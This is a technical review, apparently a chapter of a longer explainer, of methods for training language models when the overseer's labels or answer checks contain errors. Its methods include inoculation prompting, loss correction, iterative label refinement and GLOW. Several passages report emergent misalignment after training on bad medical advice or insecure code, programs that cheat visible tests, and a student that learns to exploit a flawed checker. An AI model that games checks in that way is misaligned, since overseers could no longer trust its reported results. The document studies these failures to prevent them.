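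Two teams developed this into a general method in 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to every training example, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and removed it after training. This greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, programs that cheat on tests and unpopular tastes in art. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code.

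In the formula, the instruction changes the likelihoods. If someone asks for a wrong answer, a helpful author will give one about as often as a bad adviser would. The two likelihoods are then nearly equal, so the wrong answer provides almost no evidence about which author wrote it.

Tan and colleagues also propose a simpler mechanism. An instruction that makes the bad answer less surprising lowers the loss on it, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. They tested this with harmless traits by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but later answered in English. The model can't have done this because it judged the author to be malicious, although it could still have treated the instruction as the reason for the Spanish.

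The content of the instruction matters. A prompt saying that the assistant's code often has subtle errors worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a single training run in which researchers steered a model away from the bad persona while it trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment afterwards rose from about 24% to about 51%, perhaps because steering had made the bad answers more surprising.

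Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on an error much like an overseer's bias. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews on data where reviews had high scores if they mentioned the atmosphere and low scores otherwise. The test reviews had the opposite pattern. Ordinary training taught the model to rely on mentions of the atmosphere. Training with an added instruction to score reviews higher if they mentioned the atmosphere recovered most of the lost accuracy, because the instruction could account for that part of the pattern.

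In another experiment by Wichers and colleagues, every training example was a program that passed one visible test by cheating. When trained with some instructions that asked for such programs, Qwen-2-7B wrote more correct programs than it had before training. They suggest that the model still learned from the bad examples how to follow instructions and write valid code.

Instructions that produced the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. Wording also mattered. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to behave as if the user's solution was right worked much better than telling it to respond as if the solution was right. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often fail to bring out the bad behaviour, possibly because safety-trained models refuse, and that asking for a "villainous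 and wicked advisor" worked better than the alternatives.

After inoculation, the training prompt can also still trigger the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they used the same instruction in later conversations, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. After training on the other model's answers, even an instruction to give right answers to trivia questions could trigger misalignment. Useful habits can come to depend on the training prompt in the same way, according to research that *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites.

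When a developer doesn't know what mistakes an overseer makes, the main difficulty is writing the instruction. Wichers and colleagues got the best results on restaurant reviews when the instruction specified which reviews to score higher. Instructions that named the wrong topic, such as food, did much worse. A developer who knows that an overseer trusts ringed mushrooms can write that into the training prompts. A general instruction about malice requires less knowledge, but it addresses the inference that the author is malicious and would leave the student's belief about ringed mushrooms unchanged.

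## Training methods that try to keep the skill and drop the error

Inoculation prompting leaves the wrong answers in the training set and tries to change what the model infers from them. Developers can also adjust the loss to allow for the errors, remove or replace bad demonstrations, give some demonstrations more weight, or collect the overseer's answers in a different way. How well these methods work depends on the kind of errors the overseer makes and on whether the developer has another source of answers without the same errors.

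### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows how often an overseer makes each kind of mistake can work back from the overseer's labels to the truth. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, described two ways to do this. Both use a table of error rates, such as this one for an overseer who labels photographs of mushrooms:

| | Labelled edible | Labelled poisonous |
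|---|---|---|
| Truly edible | 90% | 10% |
| Truly poisonous | 30% | 70% |

If a student gives a mushroom a probability $p$ of being edible, it should expect the overseer to label it edible with probability

$$0.9p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.$$

Forward correction applies the ordinary loss to this converted probability instead of to $p$. Suppose an edible and a poisonous species look identical in photographs, and the overseer labels 54% of the photographs edible. An ordinary student learns to answer "edible". With forward correction, the loss is lowest when $0.3 + 0.6p = 0.54$, which gives $p = 0.4$, so the student answers "poisonous", which is right more often.

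Backward correction inverts the table and applies the inverse to the loss. The student's ordinary loss is $\ell_e$ if the label is "edible" and $\ell_p$ if the label is "poisonous". The corrected loss is $\tfrac{7}{6}\ell_e - \tfrac{1}{6}\ell_p$ for a photograph labelled edible and $\tfrac{3}{2}\ell_p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ell_e$ for one labelled poisonous. A truly edible mushroom gets the first corrected loss 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so its average loss is exactly $\ell_e$, as if every label were right. In experiments by Patrini and colleagues, forward correction worked better than backward correction.

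Both methods assume that the error rate depends only on the true answer. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls this the standard assumption and says it has worked in practice even where error rates may vary between inputs.

The correction fails when the overseer has a blind spot. Suppose the 30% of poisonous mushrooms that the overseer labels edible are exactly the ones with ringed stems. The table stays the same, because it contains only averages. But the overseer labels every poisonous ringed mushroom "edible", and the corrected loss for that label, $-\log(0.3 + 0.6p)$, is lowest at $p = 1$, so the student still learns that these mushrooms are edible. The correction can also create new errors. If the overseer labels some other group perfectly and 54% of it is edible, the student will wrongly lower its estimate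 to 40%.

A separate table for ringed mushrooms wouldn't solve the problem, because an overseer who calls them all edible gives the edible and poisonous ones the same label. The table's two rows are then identical, so it can't be inverted.

Even an accurate table may not be enough when data are limited. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) gave image classifiers the true error rates. With forward correction, accuracy rose at first, then fell to the level of training without any correction. They attribute the fall to memorisation. A student that fits one photograph's "edible" label lowers the corrected loss by raising $p$ to 1, as it would with the ordinary loss.

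In reinforcement learning, the errors to correct are those of the answer check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one study, a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, and forward correction raised the model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. The researchers estimated the error rate by having a second model review about 10% of the rejected answers, so the method had some outside evidence of which answers were right. In another study, the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, and forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

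### Filtering by final answer

Most developers use a simpler method. They sample several traces for each problem and keep those whose conclusion matches a reference answer. This removes Chelsea's trace, including its three correct steps.

Filtering also removes some correct traces. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct maths answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. The checkers had usually rejected these because of their language, formatting or notation. Because such rejections follow a pattern, they can leave the student with few examples of some valid ways to answer, whereas random rejections would only make the training set smaller.

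Unsound traces can also pass the filter. The trace that counted the same three course programmes three times would pass, and so would a lucky guess. Suppose a teacher can work out 10% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It guesses right on another 22.5%, so 69% of the traces that pass are guesses. This share falls as the teacher improves or the number of possible answers grows, so the problem is worst for hard multiple-choice questions.

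The method also assumes that the reference answers are right. If they come from an overseer who is consistently wrong about something, filtering makes that error more common in the training data. For example, a teacher model might call poisonous ringed mushrooms edible in only 30% of its traces, and a student trained on all of those traces could still give the right answer under greedy decoding. But if the overseer believes the mushrooms are edible, all the traces left after filtering would have the wrong answer.

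### Using the student to replace suspect demonstrations

Ye and colleagues designed *iterative label refinement* for overseers who write unreliable demonstrations but can compare two answers. Each round has four steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune one copy of the pretrained model on each half.
2. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the overseer to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, and replace the demonstration if the new answer wins. Replace at most 15% per round, starting with the comparisons in which the overseer is most confident.
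4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the revised set.

The split matters because a student often repeats its overseer's mistakes on questions it has trained on, but is more likely to do better than its overseer on new ones.

Ye and colleagues compared this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on comparisons. DPO starts from the fine-tuned student and raises the probability of answers that win comparisons relative to those that lose. In one experiment, a model with two billion parameters wrote the demonstrations for GSM8K, and a classifier built on the same model made the comparisons. The student had seven billion parameters.

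| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The difference is only a few points, but label refinement also beat DPO in three other settings: maths with larger models, database queries and safe instruction-following.

Ye and colleagues argue that DPO failed because the student needed both to change a lot and to stay close to the starting model. It had to change a lot to unlearn the overseer's mistakes, which it had learned from the demonstrations. But when the comparisons are unreliable too, a student that changes a lot learns to write answers that win comparisons without being right. DPO penalizes the student for moving away from the starting model. A strong penalty keeps it from learning to win comparisons with wrong answers, but also keeps it from unlearning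 the overseer's mistakes. With perfect comparisons, DPO worked well under a weak penalty.

Label refinement avoids this conflict because it uses the comparisons only to edit the data. Each round trains a fresh model, which has no learned mistakes to undo and imitates answers instead of searching for ones that would win the comparisons.

Three versions of DPO with modified losses, two of them designed for random errors in the comparisons, didn't solve the problem. They ended the fourth round between 33.9% and 35.3%. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because their overseers' errors were systematic.

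They also ran the test with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. Label refinement again did better than DPO. One person, asked to explain the term "random forest", described an unmapped forest. A worker then replaced this with the student's answer, which correctly described a machine-learning method.

The data improves only if the overseer chooses the better answer more than half the time. An overseer could do so across the whole dataset but still fail on ringed mushrooms, where they would reject every correction and might accept new mistakes. Leaving out the comparisons isn't a solution, since accuracy fell in all four settings when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without using comparisons. A developer would need better comparisons on the questions the overseer gets wrong, perhaps from a form of debate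 that tolerates a limited share of human error.

### Correcting bad answers instead of deleting them

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, studied emergent misalignment to compare two ways of handling the bad demonstrations a developer has found: deleting them and correcting them. The training set consisted of 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary conversations. Epifano picked a quarter of the bad answers at random, then either deleted them or had another model replace them with correct answers to the same questions. Every run used the same number of training steps.

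| Change to the bad answers | Misaligned answers to other questions | Bad answers left in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 50% |
| A quarter deleted | 26.8% | 43% |
| A quarter corrected | 19.5% | 38% |
| Half deleted | 26.3% | 33% |
| Half corrected | 14.1% | 25% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad answers cut misalignment by about a third, while deleting a quarter made no clear difference. The share of bad answers left in the training set can't explain this. Deleting half of them left a smaller share than correcting a quarter (last column, calculated from the sizes of the training sets), yet the model was misaligned more often. The correct medical answers must have had an effect of their own.

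Correcting a quarter of the bad answers also led to better medical advice than deleting them, with answers to new medical questions scoring about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Correction also reduced misalignment more than deletion did in a second model and in a test with bad financial advice. Each condition had only three runs, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

Corrections on subjects other than medicine also reduced misalignment. When Epifano added 1,712 careful answers about subjects such as bicycles and pets, without deleting anything, misalignment fell to 22.7%, but the medical advice did not measurably improve. This makes sense if fine-tuning works partly by changing what the model infers about the author. Good advice on any subject is evidence that the author is not a bad adviser, but the model can learn medicine only from medical answers.

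Correct answers also helped after a model had become misaligned. A short round of further training on corrected medical answers lowered misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%, and correct answers to different medical questions worked equally well. The same amount of training on ordinary conversations lowered it only to 14.9%. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the bad data could still bring out misalignment after similar repairs, but Epifano didn't test for this.

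Epifano could do all this because the bad answers were labeled and another model could supply the correct ones. A developer whose overseer sincerely believes the bad advice would need another source for both the labels and the correct answers.

### Weighting examples by learning progress

Tian and colleagues kept every trace, right or wrong, and changed how much each one counts. Their method, gain-based loss weighting (GLOW), measures how far the loss on a trace fell between one pass through the data and the next. If the fall is $\Delta_i$ for trace $i$, its new weight is

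$$w_i = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta_i}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the developer chooses. A trace whose loss hasn't changed gets a weight of $0.5\alpha$. If the loss has fallen enough to make $\beta\Delta_i = 2$, the weight is about $0.12\alpha$. Training therefore concentrates on traces that the student is slow to learn, which early in training tended to be wrong ones.

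Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.2% in maths and 67.3% in general reasoning when trained with GLOW on a mixture of correct and wrong maths traces, compared with 52.7% and 65.6% after ordinary training on the same mixture. All five students did better with GLOW in both areas, whether they trained on maths traces or MMLU traces, though in one case by only 0.02 points. After later reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still scored higher on MMLU with GLOW (76.5%) than without it (72.8%).

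GLOW gives more weight to examples the student learns slowly, on the assumption that they are useful. But students also learn random errors slowly, because no pattern predicts them, so GLOW would give those errors more weight too. Feng and colleagues describe how many methods for noisy labels do the opposite, treating examples with a small loss as clean and dropping the rest. GLOW does reduce the weight of a systematic error that is easy to learn, but only after the student has learned it.

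GLOW's results don't show whether its approach works for real mistakes, because many of the maths traces that Tian and colleagues counted as wrong probably had right answers.

### Wrong traces as examples to avoid

A developer can also use a wrong trace to show the student what not to write. Setlur and colleagues found in 2024 that adding the student's own wrong solutions to its maths training improved its results about as much as having eight times as much synthetic data. The gains depended on identifying which steps caused the errors. The researchers had a model finish a solution several times from a given step and counted how often it reached the right answer. If a student finishes Chelsea's problem correctly 80% of the time after the third step but only 5% of the time after it writes the wrong sum, the wrong sum is the step to avoid.

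Tian and colleagues describe other ways researchers use wrong traces. Some put them in the prompt as warnings, some have a teacher rewrite them into correct ones, and some mark each training trace as right or wrong so the student can tell them apart.

Reinforcement learning does something similar on a large scale. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the student attempts each problem several times. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the answer check accepts it and 0 if not, and its weight in training is

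$$\frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

If the check accepts two of eight traces, those two each get a weight of about +1.73 and the other six each get about −0.58. Training makes the accepted traces more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in a trace the same weight, so it also discourages the sound steps in a rejected trace unless the same steps appear in accepted ones.

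Random errors in the answer check mostly slow this process down. Gupta and Joshi explain that if the check accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones, the learning signal is multiplied by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. With 20% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, 70% of the signal remains.

Systematic errors in the check can do far more damage, because the student learns to trigger them. In one experiment in the survey, the check wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The student's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a clean check.

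Wrong reference answers do harm even when the student can't exploit them. Zhu and Kang (2026, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*) re-examined claims that models could learn well from entirely wrong reference answers, and found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Models trained with truly wrong answers did 8–10% worse on maths tests than models trained with clean data. Newer algorithms meant to tolerate such errors did no better than basic GRPO.

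### Asking the overseer about the student's own work

In SFT, every demonstration follows the teacher's solution to a problem, including any mistakes. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own solution, and at each step the teacher supplies what it would have written next. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this helps a student whose teacher makes mistakes.

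They assume an ideal expert $\pi^*$ whom the student never sees. The available teacher follows the ideal expert most of the time, but with probability $\eta$ at each step it draws from a distribution of mistakes $\nu$ instead:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s),$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next step. The student's goal is to match the ideal expert.

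Fixed demonstrations can fall short because one mistake may lead the rest of a solution through steps the ideal expert would never reach. If the teacher errs on 20% of steps, only about one in 1,000 demonstrations of a 31-step problem has no mistakes, so a student with 1,000 demonstrations would see about one example of how to take the last step from the right position. If the student can reach that position itself, it can ask the teacher for the last step 1,000 times, and about 800 of the answers will be right.

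Sriraman and colleagues proved that the difference can be this large. Suppose the ideal expert always takes the same step in a given situation, and the student knows $\eta$ and $\nu$ and chooses among $|\Pi|$ candidate strategies, one of which is the expert's. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert on solutions of $H$ steps, it needs up to about

$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)^{H+2}} \;\text{ fixed demonstrations, or }\; \frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2} \;\text{ rounds of asking the teacher,}$$

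leaving out constant factors. The first number grows exponentially with the length of the solution, and they proved that no method of learning from fixed demonstrations can avoid this in the worst case. With a 20% error rate, going from one step to 100 multiplies it by several billion. At 2% and 50 steps, however, the errors raise it less than threefold, so imitation is a reasonable choice when the teacher makes less than about one mistake per solution.

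In practice, a student can often learn from the steps after a mistake, as with the trace that adds 50 expenses, but in the theorem's hardest problems those steps contain no information about the right path.

The same is true of their first experiment, in which small models added 31 numbers and kept only the remainder after dividing by seven. The teacher had a 20% chance of an error at each token, and everything after its first error was random. Models trained with SFT learned nothing from this teacher. Neither did models trained with standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions. Models trained with NAIL, the version suggested by the theory, reached perfect accuracy. In NAIL, the student writes its solutions by greedy decoding, so that its own random errors don't lead it away from the correct solution.

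In a second experiment, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model taught a smaller one to solve GSM8K problems. The teacher was right about 60% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 4. With the temperature-4 teacher, only one version of NAIL produced a student that could solve any problems. These errors are mild in one respect, because the teacher's most probable token at each step is the same at both temperatures.

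If the student doesn't know the error rates, Sriraman and colleagues need a further assumption. Suppose the teacher errs on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps, and no single mistake makes up more than a fraction $\rho$ of its errors. Their guarantee then requires

$$\alpha(1+\rho) < 1,$$

which means that the right step is more common than any particular wrong one. With errors spread evenly over $K-1$ wrong answers, this is the familiar limit of $(K-1)/K$ for symmetric noise.

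An overseer who always trusts ringed stems breaks this condition, and asking that overseer about the student's own work only repeats the mistake in more places. The method also requires an overseer who can comment on every step of a partial solution, which is easy for a teacher model but would take a person a lot of time.

### Which errors each method can handle

| Method | Random errors | Systematic errors | Independent source of truth needed for systematic errors |
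|---|---|---|---|
| Loss correction | Allows for them if the error rates are known and the student doesn't memorise the labels | Fails when errors depend on the input | Yes, to measure error rates on each kind of input, or to replace labels that carry no information |
| Filtering by final answer | Removes most wrong conclusions, but not lucky guesses | Strengthens errors that the reference answers share | Yes, correct reference answers |
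| Iterative label refinement | Replaces many of them if most comparisons are right | Keeps errors that the overseer also prefers in comparisons | Yes, reliable comparisons on the affected questions |
| Correcting bad answers | Removes the errors the developer finds | Removes the errors the developer finds | Yes, to find the errors and supply correct answers |
| GLOW | May give them more weight | Has no way to tell them from the truth | Yes, but the method makes no use of one |
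| Wrong traces as examples to avoid | Errors in the answer check mostly slow learning | The student can learn to exploit errors in the answer check | Yes, an accurate answer check |
| On-policy distillation (NAIL) | Overcomes them if the right step is the most common | Reproduces the teacher's usual mistake | Yes, a teacher without the same error |
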